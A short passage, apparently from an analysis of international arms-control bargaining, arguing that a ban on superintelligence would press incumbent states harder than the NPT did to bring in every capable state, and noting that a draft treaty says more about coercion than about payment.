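Incumbents may refuse all of this, and the earlier cases suggest that they usually concede only what they must. Yet a ban on superintelligence would give them a stronger reason to bargain than the NPT did. In the example built on Verdier's model, they left the fifth state out because its compliance was worth less to them than what they would have had to give up to secure it. If a single defector could endanger everyone, they would have to bring in every capable state through payment or coercion. The draft treaty is much more specific about coercion than about payment.
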